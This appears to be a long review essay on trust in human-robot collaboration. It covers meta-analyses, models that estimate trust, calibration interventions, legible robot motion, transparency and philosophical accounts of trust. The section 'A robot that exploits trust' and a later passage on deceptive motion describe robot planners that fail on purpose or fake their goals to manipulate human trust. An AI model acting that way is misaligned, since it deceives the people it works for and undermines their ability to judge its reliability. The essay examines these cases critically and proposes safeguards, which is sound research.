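| Factor | Average correlation with trust | Average experimental effect, in standard deviations |
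|---|---|---|
| All factors | +0.26 | +0.71 |
| Robot | +0.24 | +0.67 |
| Robot's performance | +0.34 | +0.71 |
| Robot's other attributes | +0.03 | +0.47 |
| Person | +0.09 | −0.02 |
| Environment | +0.11 | +0.47 |

A correlation of 0.26 accounts for only about 7% of the variation in trust. The experimental effect, 0.71, is larger. If trust scores follow a bell curve, about three quarters of people in the higher-trust condition score above the average for the other condition. In both sets of studies, the robot's performance, which includes its reliability and its rate of false alarms, had the strongest link with trust. This gives some support to the human factors view, since people could hardly match their trust to a robot's reliability if reliability had no effect on their trust.

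The evidence was thin, however. The experimental figures for performance and for the person each come from two studies. Nearly all the studies measured trust only once, by asking people after they had finished with the robot. The number of studies is also unclear. The journal article reports collecting 29, of which 10 supplied correlations and 11 supplied experimental effects. The longer US Army Research Laboratory version, *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Human-Robot Trust* (2011), reports that 19 of 168 articles met the criteria. It gives 29 as the number of empirical articles that the researchers rejected.

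Hancock and four other researchers updated the analysis in *Evolving Trust in Robots* (2021). They kept the three categories, renaming the environment "context", and found significant individual factors in every category, including the person. The near-zero effect of the person in 2011 was therefore probably due to a shortage of studies, as Hancock and colleagues had warned.

In *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues (2024) examined vulnerability, the part of Lee and See's definition of trust that experiments tend to neglect. They sorted 21 studies by what made the participants vulnerable. Overall, the changes that experimenters made to robots raised trust by 0.36 standard deviations, or by 0.33 when four extreme results out of 36 were removed. The results varied widely. With all 36 included, the analysis implies that the effect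 in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from −0.74 to +1.45 standard deviations.

| What made participants vulnerable | Studies | Effects | Average effect on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| They relied on a robot of unknown competence | 7 | 15 | 0.49 |
| The robot asked for private information | 4 | 7 | 0.26 |
| They could lose money in a game | 5 | 10 | 0.26 |
| They were close to a large, heavy robot | 3 | 3 | 0.13 |

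McKenna and colleagues conclude that developers should focus on performance. But the four categories did not differ significantly, and studies in the first category often changed something other than performance, such as the robot's voice or where it looked. The 0.49 therefore doesn't measure how much trust rises when a robot becomes more reliable.

The last row of the table is the closest to workbench conditions, but it has the weakest evidence. It is based on three effects. McKenna and colleagues also removed four extreme results, and two of them, both strongly negative (−0.59 and −0.99), came from experiments with large robots. It is hard to say from this evidence what makes people trust a machine that could injure them.

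A bigger problem with using these analyses to support the human factors view is that they count any rise in trust as a positive effect, whether or not the robot deserved it. Hancock and colleagues themselves call for research that compares people's perceptions with what robots can do. They also describe SWORD, a combat robot that the US military sent to Iraq in 2007. Soldiers never used it in the field, because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly and they did not trust it to be safe. Hancock and colleagues use this to illustrate how hard it is to trust robots in combat. But given those malfunctions, the soldiers may have been right to distrust it, and training them to trust it would have made things worse.

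A robot can also gain trust through its manner. Heron and Lau (2026), in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, had people solve puzzles with a small talking robot. In one puzzle, they asked the robot yes-or-no questions to identify a suspect out of 24. One version of the robot offered encouragement and help when a participant seemed frustrated or stuck, while the other mostly answered when asked. When communication worked well enough, people trusted the encouraging robot more, although there was no reliable difference in how accurately they solved the puzzles. The study was a small pilot, and because of dropouts the assignment to groups was not fully random, but it still illustrates how a change in manner can raise trust without an obvious gain in reliability.

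### Treating trust as a hidden state

A robot could try to correct a mismatch between a person's trust and its reliability while it works, but to do so it needs to estimate how much the person trusts it. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) built a system of this kind for clearing a table. The robot arm chooses the order in which it reaches for three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Each time it reaches, the person can let it continue or step in and pick up the object themselves.

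Their system is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical framework for choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden. Here the hidden part is the person's trust, which the model represents as a level from 1 to 7. The robot can't observe this level, so it keeps a probability for each of the seven and updates those probabilities as the work goes on.

Trust changes with each outcome. If the person's trust is now θ, the model predicts that it will next be

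new θ = *a* × θ + *b*, plus random variation,

where *a* and *b* depend on what just happened, for example that the robot picked up the can or dropped the glass. Chen and colleagues estimated these values from 222 people, who watched videos of the robot and rated their trust after every object. They used Muir's questionnaire, which asks how far people can predict the robot, count on it, have faith in it and trust it overall. Trust rose after successes and fell after failures, and the more people trusted the robot, the more a failure cost it. With invented values of 0.7 for *a* and 0.3 for *b*, a failure would lower trust from 6 to 4.5 but from 3 only to 2.4.

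The next part of the model predicts whether the person will step in. A person with more trust assigns a higher probability, *p*, to the robot's success and weighs it against the points at stake. Participants knew these points, which are shown in this table. The last column, calculated from the points, shows how high *p* must be before letting the robot continue is better than stepping in.

| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person steps in | Success rate needed |
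|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Can | 2 | −4 | 0 | 67% |
| Glass | 3 | −9 | 0 | 75% |

Someone who thinks the robot has a 90% chance of succeeding with the glass expects 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 9 = 1.8 points from letting it try. The model turns this expected score *x* into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ), which gives an 86% chance that the person lets the robot continue. If the person thinks the robot has a 50% chance of succeeding, the expected score is −3 and the probability drops to 5%. With a sealed bottle, the same 50% belief gives a 62% chance that the person lets the robot continue, because dropping the bottle loses no points.

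The last column also suggests a way around the problem of scales. If the robot succeeds with the glass 95% of the time, a person who believes the rate is 80% underestimates the robot but still correctly lets it proceed. A person who believes the rate is 70% steps in unnecessarily. For a single decision, a person's trust only has to fall on the right side of a threshold that depends on the stakes. More exact calibration becomes useful when the same person makes many decisions with different stakes or plans many steps ahead.

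The rule for stepping in is rough, since even someone certain that the robot can pick up a bottle steps in 27% of the time. Chen and colleagues compared it with a simpler rule in which people's expectations never change, and the version with trust fitted the data better by about 3 units of log-likelihood. But it has at least three more adjustable numbers. Akaike's criterion, a common way to compare models, requires a gain of about one unit for each, so the improvement is roughly what is needed to justify the extra flexibility. The data show clearly that people stepped in more when the stakes were higher, but the evidence that trust adds much to predicting when they step in is weaker.

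The final part is the planner, which chooses the order of objects that should earn the most points over the whole task. An action can be worthwhile because it scores points now, reveals how much the person trusts the robot, or changes that trust before a more important step. Chen and colleagues compared the planner with a "myopic" robot that did not account for trust and went for the most valuable object first. They tested 201 people who watched videos online and 20 who worked with a real robot arm, and the robot never failed in these tests.

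The trust-aware robot began with the bottles and left the glass until last. In the online experiment, people stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass than with the myopic robot. In the experiment with the real arm, people never stepped in for the can and did so 71% less often for the glass. Teams with the trust-aware robot scored significantly more points in both experiments.

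This is good evidence that the order of tasks matters, but weaker evidence that estimating trust is valuable. Chen and colleagues did not test a robot with a fixed rule of starting with the easy objects, which might have done just as well. Average trust over the task also did not differ significantly between the two robots. The trust-aware robot seems to have benefited mainly from reaching for the glass at a better moment.

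### Counting successes and failures

A beta-reputation model is a simpler way to estimate trust. It counts successes and failures and treats trust as the share of successes. Both counts start at a small positive number, so that a single event doesn't push the estimate to 0 or 1.

Suppose the count for the robot arm starts at 1 success and 1 failure. After eight deliveries and two drops, there are 9 successes and 3 failures, so estimated trust is 9/12 = 0.75. People often react more strongly to a failure than to a success, so the model can give failures more weight. If the arm drops another bracket and that failure has a weight of 3, the failure count rises to 6 and trust falls to 9/15 = 0.60. The arm then needs nine successful deliveries in a row to bring the estimate back to 0.75.

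The same method can also show when trust no longer matches reliability. If every failure counted once, the arm's record after the last drop would be 9 successes and 4 failures, for an estimated reliability of about 0.69. The worker's estimated trust is 0.60, which is lower than that record justifies. The gap comes entirely from the extra weight on the last failure, which reflects the worker's reaction to it. Whether that reaction is a mistake depends on what the failure revealed about the arm. If a worn gripper pad caused the drop, the worker has good reason to expect more drops, and the simple count is out of date.

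The model's estimate also becomes steadier as the record grows. A count of 90 successes and 30 failures gives the same estimate as 9 and 3, but one more drop hardly changes the estimate based on the larger count. This is realistic for a worker who has used the arm for months. It becomes a weakness if the arm changes suddenly, because the long record makes the estimate slow to reflect the change.

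Dagdanov, Andrejević and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales*, point out that the usual version updates its estimate only after a task ends. In their experiment, a robot arm carried tiles to a target position. People first demonstrated the task by guiding the arm by hand, and software learned from these demonstrations how to score each small step of the arm's movement. The scores then updated the trust estimate at each of the 20 steps. The researchers fitted the starting counts and the weights for success and failure to each person's trust ratings.

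People gave those ratings only after the arm had finished, so the study could not directly check the estimates in between. To calculate with the ratings, Dagdanov and colleagues converted them to percentages, treating "neutral" as 50%, but a person who answers "neutral" may not mean that the arm will succeed half the time. The system did not yet use the estimates to change the robot's behaviour.

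### Reading trust from people's movements

Counting models infer trust from what the robot does, so they predict the same trust for two people who have seen the same events and have the same weights. Another approach infers trust from how the person behaves. In *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability*, Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2025) had 14 people hold a beaker while a robot arm poured in coarse salt that they believed was a hazardous chemical. Over 16 rounds, the arm varied its speed, distance from the person and pouring height, and participants repeatedly chose which of two motions they trusted more.

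A machine-learning system predicted these choices with 84% accuracy using data from sensors on people's bodies. The most useful signals were how quickly people moved after the arm started and how much attention they paid to the task. However, more attention to the task went with more trust in a motion for one participant and less trust for another, so a system trained on one worker might be inaccurate for another.

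The 84% is probably too high. Campagna and colleagues added 630 artificial comparisons to the 210 from the experiment, and labelled each artificial one based on the most similar real ones. The description suggests that the test data also included artificial comparisons, which would be easier to classify than real ones. The system also predicted which of two motions a person preferred, which doesn't establish whether they trusted the arm too much. Someone might prefer the faster motion because it saved time. Campagna and colleagues plan to let the estimates adjust the robot during work, but they did not test this.

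### When the system notices a mismatch

An estimate is useful for calibration only if a mismatch can be corrected. The most detailed recent test of this step, *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026), used a chatbot. Its system continuously compares a score for the person's trust with a score for the chatbot's trustworthiness. If trust is too high, it warns the person to check the output because the system can make mistakes. If trust is too low, it tells them that the system generally performs well.

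Fifteen people used a chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks over 144 recorded steps. An observer sometimes secretly inserted flaws into the chatbot's work and recorded how serious each was, which lowered the chatbot's trustworthiness score. In 16 of 25 cases, the person's trust score did not change after a flaw.

The warnings did little better. The trust score stayed the same on 21 of the 26 steps where the person trusted the chatbot too much and the system gave only a warning. A permanent "be careful" sign on the robot arm might well have the same problem, since workers can't learn from it whether a particular bracket is likely to fall.

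Correcting the chatbot's work was more effective. All six corrections made while people were overtrusting it narrowed the gap, although in three of those cases the person's trust went up. The gap shrank because the chatbot's score rose. This result is partly built in, because the system counts every correction as evidence of trustworthiness. But it draws attention to an option that is easy to forget when one thinks of calibration as a problem with people. If workers trust an arm that drops oily brackets, the manufacturer can also fit a better gripper. (Explanations are another possible remedy, and whether people need them is a separate question.)

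Ding and colleagues also found that their system's estimate of the mismatch between trust and trustworthiness was wrong before anyone had used the chatbot. They had set the chatbot's initial trustworthiness at 0.925, the underlying model's score on a general-knowledge test. Participants' initial trust averaged 0.658, so the system classified all 15 as trusting the chatbot too little. A robot arm would have the same problem if its trustworthiness score came from the supplier's tests with clean, dry parts. The system would classify a worker who hesitated over an oily bracket as overcautious and encourage them to trust the arm more.

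The system was also oversensitive. On 103 of the 144 steps, the gap was large enough to call for action, and the lower thresholds set for the riskier legal tasks did not make the system act more often on them. Ding and colleagues did not design the study to show cause and effect, and the observer chose when to intervene. The study does show how much a calibration system depends on the quality of its estimate of trustworthiness. Calibration would be much easier if the machine could accurately estimate its own reliability in every situation.

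### A robot that exploits trust

A robot that can predict what will raise or lower a person's trust can also manipulate it. Chen and colleagues found a mild form of this in a simulation where the robot would drop the wine glass nine times in ten and could fail on purpose with any object. The robot first reached for the can to test whether the person would step in. If the person let it continue, which suggested high trust, the robot deliberately failed with the bottles, which made the person more likely to take over when it reached for the glass.

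The deception protected the person's glass. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the planner that maximised the team's score averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for one that maximised trust. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that more trust is not always better, which is the central claim of the human factors view. But the robot reduced the person's trust by giving them false evidence about its ability, since it could pick up the bottles without difficulty.

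The method also undermines its own purpose if people find out about it. Chen and colleagues assume that people working with a robot do not expect it to deceive them, and that trust therefore depends mainly on how able the robot seems. A worker who learns that the arm sometimes drops things on purpose can no longer take a drop as a sign of what it can't do, so the arm's record becomes much less useful for calibrating trust.

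The robot that never failed raises a similar problem. Picking up three plastic bottles is weak evidence that a robot can handle a wine glass. People who became more willing to let it try the glass were extending their trust from one function to another, which Lee and See call low specificity. Their trust turned out to be roughly right because this robot could handle the glass, but the bottles would have increased their trust in the same way if it couldn't.

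Whether the planner protects or exploits the person depends on its reward. Suppose a manufacturer changes only the reward, giving the robot 3 points for each glass it moves and 0 for each one it breaks, because the customer pays for the glass. If the robot still drops nine in ten, each attempt is worth 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 points to the manufacturer and 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points to the customer. The planner would do best by building up trust with the bottles so that the customer doesn't step in to save the glass.

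The most direct remedy is to make the robot's reward reflect what happens to the person, including harm, and never to reward trust for its own sake. Chen and colleagues wrote their table of points by hand, but they note that a suitable reward may be difficult to specify for real work, and they suggest learning it from human demonstrations. A reward learned this way could still leave out harms absent from the demonstrations.

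A second remedy is to let the robot influence trust only in ways that reveal its limits, not fake them. Chen and colleagues' arm failed on purpose partly because it couldn't speak. A robot with a screen could tell the person that it is likely to drop the glass. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* tested a similar option, in which the robot could ask its supervisor for help. Asking earned 1 point, a successful attempt earned 3, and a failed one lost 4. If the supervisor doesn't step in, asking therefore scores better on average whenever the robot's chance of success is below 5/7, or about 71%. The researchers' estimates suggest that asking for help with difficult objects can increase trust, and their trust-aware robot performed better than one that ignored trust. A robot may therefore be able to admit its limits and still work well with people.

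Asking for help could become a tactic if a robot did it only to seem modest. One safeguard is to show people the system's estimates about them. Ding and colleagues showed participants both scores and the gap between them during the work. A worker who could see that the arm had rated their trust as too low would at least know why it had started with the easy parts, and a safety inspector could check the record for patterns that benefit the manufacturer.

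The law covers only some of these cases. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 prohibits AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban might cover a robot arm that hid its failure rate so that workers kept their hands near it, but probably not one that dropped a few bottles to make its owner more careful.

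## The case for robots whose movements can be read

A worker needs a record of a robot arm's successes and failures to match their trust to its reliability, but even a long record is of limited help in judging the movement the arm is making now. Some roboticists therefore want robots to move in ways that show what they are about to do, so that the worker can find out by watching and has less to take on trust.

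This view contradicts the first step in the argument for trust, that the causes of the robot's behaviour are hidden. A robot's goal is one of those causes, and designers can choose movements that reveal it. Suppose the arm at the bench fetches either brackets or hinges from two neighbouring bins, and the worker needs a different screwdriver for each. A worker who can tell early which bin the arm is reaching for can have the right screwdriver ready before the part arrives.

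### Predictable motion and legible motion

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties of a robot's motion. Predictability is how well the motion matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal expects. Legibility is how quickly and clearly the motion reveals the goal to an observer who does not know it.

A worker who knew the arm was fetching hinges would expect it to reach straight for the hinge bin. But because the bins are side by side, a straight reach looks like a reach for brackets most of the way. If the arm first swings wide, away from the bracket bin, a worker can tell its goal sooner, though one who already knew the goal may wonder about the detour. Experiments by Dragan and colleagues confirmed that predictability and legibility can conflict.

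To plan either kind of motion, a robot needs a model of the person watching. The 2013 model starts from the principle of rational action, an idea from psychology that people expect an agent to pursue its goal efficiently. The robot gives every possible motion a cost, which is lower for more efficient motions. For reaches across a table, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, used this cost in 2015:

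*C* = ½ ∫ (velocity)² d*t*

When every motion takes the same time, this cost function favours short, even movements. The most predictable motion is the one that minimises the function while reaching the goal without hitting anything.

An observer who doesn't know the goal compares the motion so far with the best way of reaching each candidate. In the model, the probability they give to a goal *G* is

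*P*(*G* | motion so far) = (1/*Z*) × *P*(*G*) × exp(−*C* − *V*(now, *G*)) / exp(−*V*(start, *G*))

Here *C* is the cost of the motion so far, and *V*(now, *G*) and *V*(start, *G*) are the lowest possible costs of reaching *G* from the arm's present position and from the start. *P*(*G*) is the observer's prior, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. A goal becomes more probable the less the motion so far looks like a detour on the way to it.

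An invented example with two cups illustrates the calculation. The observer at first thinks both cups are equally likely to be the target, and the best possible reach to either has a cost of 10. The table compares two reaches for the same cup, each partway through.

| | Direct reach | Exaggerated reach |
|---|---|---|
| Cost so far | 4 | 4.5 |
| Lowest remaining cost to the true cup | 6.2 | 6.5 |
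| Lowest remaining cost to the other cup | 6.8 | 8.0 |
| Observer's probability for the true cup | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Total cost of reaching the true cup | 10.2 | 11 |

For the direct reach, the true cup gets a weight of exp(−4 − 6.2 + 10), or about 0.82, and the other cup gets exp(−4 − 6.8 + 10), or about 0.45. The observer gives the true cup a probability of 0.82/(0.82 + 0.45), or about 0.65. For the exaggerated reach, the weights are about 0.37 and 0.08, which raises the probability to about 0.82. The exaggerated reach has a higher total cost, 11 instead of 10.2. If the probability of a motion falls exponentially with its cost, as the model assumes, an observer who knows the goal would find the direct reach about 2.2 times as likely as the exaggerated one.

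To plan a legible motion, the robot looks for the one with the highest score over its whole course:

legibility = ∫ *P*(true goal | motion up to *t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* / ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*

The weight *f*(*t*) is larger near the beginning, when the information is most useful to the observer. Suppose an observer's probability for the true cup is 0.55 early in a direct reach, 0.65 in the middle and 0.90 near the end, and the weights are 3, 2 and 1. The score is then about 0.64. If an exaggerated reach gives 0.70, 0.82 and 0.95, its score is about 0.78, and most of the gain comes from the early part.

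The cost so far appears in the weight of every goal, so it cancels out, and the model does not penalise even a very wasteful motion. If the arm swung so far out that it had a remaining cost of 12 to the true cup and 16 to the other, the model's observer would be 98% sure of the true cup, while a real observer might think the arm had broken down. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, therefore limited how far the planner could depart from the expected motion. They call this limit a "trust region", a term from optimisation that is unrelated to trust in the robot. In their tests with novices, legibility rose inside the limit, but beyond it the motion became confusing and people were less confident that they knew the robot's intent.

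### Fitting the model to real observers

A motion that is efficient by the robot's measure may not seem efficient to people. Campagna and colleagues score the smoothness of a motion by its jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. They argue that high-jerk movements can look erratic and so reduce both predictability and trust. A planner that minimises squared velocity could therefore choose a reach that seems less natural to a worker who dislikes jerk.

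Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, avoid choosing a cost. As part of a wider framework for trustworthy robots, they define both properties in terms of *p*, a model of people's expectations that researchers can fit to data:

predictability = (1/*N*) × log *p*(whole motion | true goal, context)

legibility at time *t* = *p*(true goal | motion up to *t*, context)

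*N* is the number of time steps in the motion. Overall legibility is again an average over time that weights earlier moments more heavily. If *p* followed the costs in the two-cup example and each reach had 20 steps, the direct reach would score 0.8/20 = 0.04 higher on predictability.

Averaging over steps can hide the moment that matters most to a person standing next to the arm. Suppose each of 100 steps in a normal motion has a log-probability of −1, so the motion scores −1. If one step is instead a lunge at −20, the score only drops to −1.19. Pagliarani and colleagues warn that a single unexplained lunge may outweigh many normal runs, and they want researchers to report rare and extreme behaviour as well.

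They suggest two kinds of data for fitting *p*. People could demonstrate how they would want a robot to move for a known goal, and researchers could record when people step in to stop or correct it. The method multiplies the probability of each motion by the chance that people let it run. For example, 70% of demonstrations might be direct and 30% might go wide. If people let the direct motion run 60% of the time, because it passes close to their hands, and the wide one 90% of the time, the products are 0.42 and 0.27. The direct motion's share then falls from 70% to about 61%.

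Pagliarani and colleagues want robots to make themselves understood mainly through motion, with lights, sounds or displays reserved for what remains ambiguous. This approach is hard to apply to the pause at the bench. While the arm stands still, the remaining costs to each goal don't change, so the observer in the 2013 model learns nothing. Designers could have a yielding arm draw back a few centimetres, which would fit Pagliarani and colleagues' advice to make fallback behaviour simple and recognisable. But an arm that has stopped because a safety function failed should not move, so it would need a lamp or a display.

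### Making tea with a robot

Dragan and colleagues tested their planners on 18 people who each prepared tea orders with a two-armed robot. For each order, the robot reached for a coloured cup while the participant worked out which cup it was reaching for and collected the matching ingredients from colour-coded bins. The third of the four orders in each round was the main test, because participants didn't know which of two cups the robot would take, and the cups stood close together.

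Every participant worked with three "programs", which produced predictable, legible and functional motion. Functional motion reaches the goal without collisions but takes no account of the observer. The researchers generated a few functional motions for each reach and chose the least legible, so the experiment shows functional motion near its worst. All the motions took the same amount of time, and the cups came in the same order in all three rounds.

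The main measure was coordination time, which ran from the robot's first movement until the participant named the right cup or reached for the right ingredients. In the third order, it was 33% shorter with legible motion than with predictable motion, and longest with functional motion. Seventeen of the 18 participants were quicker with legible than with predictable motion. In the first order, where the cups stood far enough apart for a direct reach to be clear, legible and predictable motion did equally well.

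The time to finish the third order improved less, and the difference between legible and predictable motion was no longer statistically significant. In the video recordings, some participants worked out the right cup sooner with legible motion but then looked back at the robot to make sure, which slowed them down. They weren't confident in their inference, and Schoeller and colleagues expect trust to provide that confidence.

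Participants also rated their trust in the robot, including whether they trusted it "to do the right thing at the right time". Trust was significantly lower with functional motion than with the other two, although the robot fetched the same cups in every round. Participants needed the robot to show its goal in time for them to respond, so they had some reason to trust it less, though someone who thinks trust should match a robot's success rate might call the drop a mistake.

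People did not trust the robot significantly more when it exaggerated its reach (legible motion) than when it took the direct path (predictable motion), although with only 18 participants the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Dragan's doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (2015), summarises the results as suggesting that predictability and legibility increase trust and comfort, which is accurate if the comparison is with functional motion.

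Participants' opinions about the motion were also less reliable than their timings. They tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable, and some called the direct reach inefficient. Across the experiment, ratings of predictability and legibility correlated at 0.91. In an online follow-up, 16 people watched the motions without having to guess a goal, and in about 70% of their choices they picked the direct reach as closer to what they had expected. People who have to work out where an arm is going seem to decide afterwards that the motion that helped them do so was the natural one.

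People can also tell legibility and predictability apart in other settings. Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues developed a questionnaire in *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024), and the answers separated into illegibility, predictability and explainability. In one of their experiments, though, the 322 participants only looked at pictures of a robot on its way to a charging station, so they didn't have to work out its goal to do a job of their own.

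One participant in the tea experiment noticed that the cups always came in the same order, and then needed almost no time to coordinate, even with functional motion. A worker who knows the routine doesn't have to infer the robot's goal from its movement. Dragan and colleagues suggest that functional motion might be enough for repetitive factory tasks with separate, known roles. Legible motion is most useful where the robot's next goal varies and the person's next action depends on it, as with the two bins.

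### Later tests with robot arms

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, applied legible motion to an arm that a person steers with a game controller while software helps. This robot has no goal of its own, so its motion has to reveal its guess about the person's goal. The software scores each possible action *a* with

legibility = log *P*(*a* | guessed goal) − log *P*(*a* | likeliest rival goal)

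and chooses the action with the best combination of this score and progress towards the guessed goal. Unlike the 2013 method, which plans a complete path, it can do this at every moment as the person changes direction.

In a test with 15 people and two boxes 8 centimetres apart, legible help reduced the effort people put into the controller by 27%. On average, they rated how intuitive the robot was at 8.3 out of 10, up from 5.1, but the reach took about 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9. Since the robot took over completely when people let go of the stick, the drop in effort suggests that they relied on it more, though Liu and colleagues did not ask whether they also trusted it more.

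An on-screen version with 20 people shows why they could let go. Halfway through each attempt, the researchers asked which of two goals the robot had guessed. People answered correctly in 54% of trials with ordinary help, barely better than chance, and in 96% with legible help. Doubling the weight on legibility raised this to 99% but did not improve people's ratings of the collaboration, and some found the robot too assertive. Liu and colleagues did not directly test a robot that is confident and wrong, but they note that legible help could make its mistake easier to see but also harder to ignore.

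The results were less encouraging when people had to judge whether a robot would succeed. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to supervise a robot arm that put coloured shapes into matching holes. Each person watched 64 placements and could push the arm to correct its course. Without correction, the arm would have succeeded in 75% of placements for half the participants and in 25% for the rest. It moved predictably, legibly or in a way that obscured its goal.

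Wang and colleagues expected legible motion to help people predict success and failure, but they found no significant effect. The arm's competence mattered more. People missed 11% of the necessary corrections with the poor arm and 3% with the good one, but made unnecessary corrections more often with the good arm, at 10% against 2%. The researchers suggest that people hold a good robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. With only 10 people for each combination of competence and motion, the experiment may have missed a real effect of legibility. Participants also filled in a trust questionnaire, but the researchers don't report the results.

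The task may also explain the lack of an effect. In half of the arm's planned failures, it headed for a spot near the right hole and would have put the shape down on the bench. Legible motion can make it obvious which hole the arm is aiming for, but it doesn't show whether the arm can reach it. A worker who can read the arm's goal perfectly therefore still needs some idea of how often the arm succeeds.

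These results also complicate Pagliarani and colleagues' plan to learn people's expectations from their interventions. If supervisors tolerate odd behaviour from a poor robot and correct good behaviour from a competent one, the same motion will seem more or less expected depending on the robot's earlier record. Researchers would have to separate the effect of that record from the effect of the motion itself before using the data to plan motion.

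Reading a robot's motion also means relying on whoever programmed it. Dragan's thesis extends the legibility model to deception. A planner that can find a motion to make the true goal look likely can also find one to make a false goal look likely. In the two-cup example, the arm would bend towards the cup that isn't its goal until the last moment. A manufacturer has little reason to program this into an arm that hands over brackets, but the worker can't rule it out by watching a single reach.

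### When a team does better if the robot gives less away

Making a robot readable takes time, and people may need several observations before they respond to what it reveals. Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey (2023), in *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?*, asked whether this is always worth it. They model the work as a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward. The robot has a type, such as "capable" or "confused", which the person doesn't know. After each robot action, the person updates their belief *b* about the type:

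new *b*(type) ∝ old *b*(type) × *P*(action | type)

In this model, a robot is opaque if the person ends up with the same belief whatever its type. It is "fully" opaque if this holds however the person acts, and "rationally" opaque if it holds for a person who acts optimally. To find the best behaviour for both partners, Sagheb and colleagues calculate the value of being in a state *s* with a belief *b*:

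*V*(*s*, *b*) = *r*(*s*) + max Σ *b*(type) × *V*(next *s*, next *b*)

The current reward is *r*(*s*). The sum averages future value over the robot's possible types, and the maximum is over the person's action and the action each type of robot would take. Revealing the type is worthwhile when the gain from better decisions later outweighs the immediate loss.

In the simplest example from Sagheb and colleagues, a person and a robot start at 0.6 on a line from 0 to 2 and move together for five steps. They get 1 point for finishing at the near block, at 0, and 2 points for the far block, at 2. The person can move 0.2 per step in either direction or stay put. A capable robot can add 0.1 in either direction, while a confused one can only add 0.1 to the left. The person thinks there is a 20% chance that the robot is capable. The best strategy is for both types of robot to always move left, so the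 team collects 1 point and the person never learns which type the robot was.

This result depends on the person learning slowly. Suppose the person recognises a capable robot the first time it moves right, and tries one step to the right. With a capable robot, the team reaches 0.9 and can still get to the far block in the four remaining steps. With a confused one, it reaches 0.7 and has time to go back to the near block. The average reward is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, more than a guaranteed 1. In this version, the capable robot should show what it can do.

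Sagheb and colleagues' simulations fit this reading. Opaque behaviour was optimal from more starting positions when the simulated person learned slowly or forgot what the robot had done. It was also optimal more often when the task was short. With only a few steps, it could be the best choice even when the person was an ideal learner, because they had no time to use the information.

They then tested the idea on people. In an online study, 30 participants shared control of a simulated car for three steps at a time, and scored higher overall with opaque robots than with robots that got a bonus for revealing their type. In a second study, 13 people took turns with a real robot arm to build towers of six blocks. They identified the arm's type correctly 75% of the time when it was transparent and 48% of the time when it was opaque, which is no better than guessing. Yet they scored higher with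 the opaque arm. Participants did not clearly prefer one kind of robot in either study.

The opaque arm hid its ability but was easy to anticipate, since it chose the same block whether it was capable or confused. Sagheb and colleagues suggest that this consistency may have helped people coordinate with it. The scoring also strongly favored consistency, because the team gained half a point when both partners picked the same block and lost half a point when they didn't, while a taller block added only a tenth of a point. A mismatch instead of a match lowered the score by one point, as much as ten taller blocks would add. The experiment is good evidence that revealing a robot's ability can hinder a short task, but it isn't evidence against making the robot's next action clear.

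The studies measured rewards and preferences, so the role of trust remains open. The model also assumes that the robot shares the person's goals, which removes one of the main reasons a person might need to trust it. The tower experiment does show that people can coordinate well with an arm without knowing what it is capable of, but they can't match their trust to an ability they can't detect. This does no harm as long as the arm only attempts what a confused robot could do. A worker could build small towers with such an arm for months and still not know whether to stand near it when someone asks it to lift a large block.

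## The case that reliance is enough

A worker who builds small towers with a robot arm of unknown ability relies on it every day. Some philosophers think this worker cannot trust the arm, because nobody can trust a robot. If they are right, collaboration does not require trust, since people already collaborate with robots. Other writers accept that trust may be possible but think good safeguards make it unnecessary. Either objection could succeed without the other.

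### Reliance without good will

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Baier separates trust from reliance. For her, to trust people is to rely on their good will towards you, rather than on their habits or their fear. When someone poisons food on a shop's shelves, the customers may have no choice but to keep buying there. They still rely on the shop, and perhaps on a poisoner's fear of the new security guards, but they no longer trust. Kant's neighbours used his regular routine as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them.

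Part of Baier's account fits the worker at the bench. She points out that we need help looking after the things we value, so we let others get close enough to harm them. The worker lets the gripper near their fingers for much the same reason, since an arm that stayed out of reach couldn't hand over anything. But the risk Baier has in mind is that the other party will turn out to be hostile or indifferent. An arm has no good will in the first place, so the worker relies on it as Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits, though the worker has more to lose.

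Even trust in people may not require good will. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, cites Onora O'Neill's observation that a patient may trust a doctor purely for being professional. Katherine Hawley therefore replaced good will with commitment. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* explains, she holds that you trust someone to do something if you believe they have a commitment to do it and you rely on them to meet it. Suppose a colleague often brings too much lunch and you eat the leftovers. If there are none one day, you go hungry but have no complaint, whereas you could reasonably feel betrayed if the two of you had arranged to eat together. A shelf that gives way under a vase has broken no commitment, so it would be wrong to feel betrayed by it.

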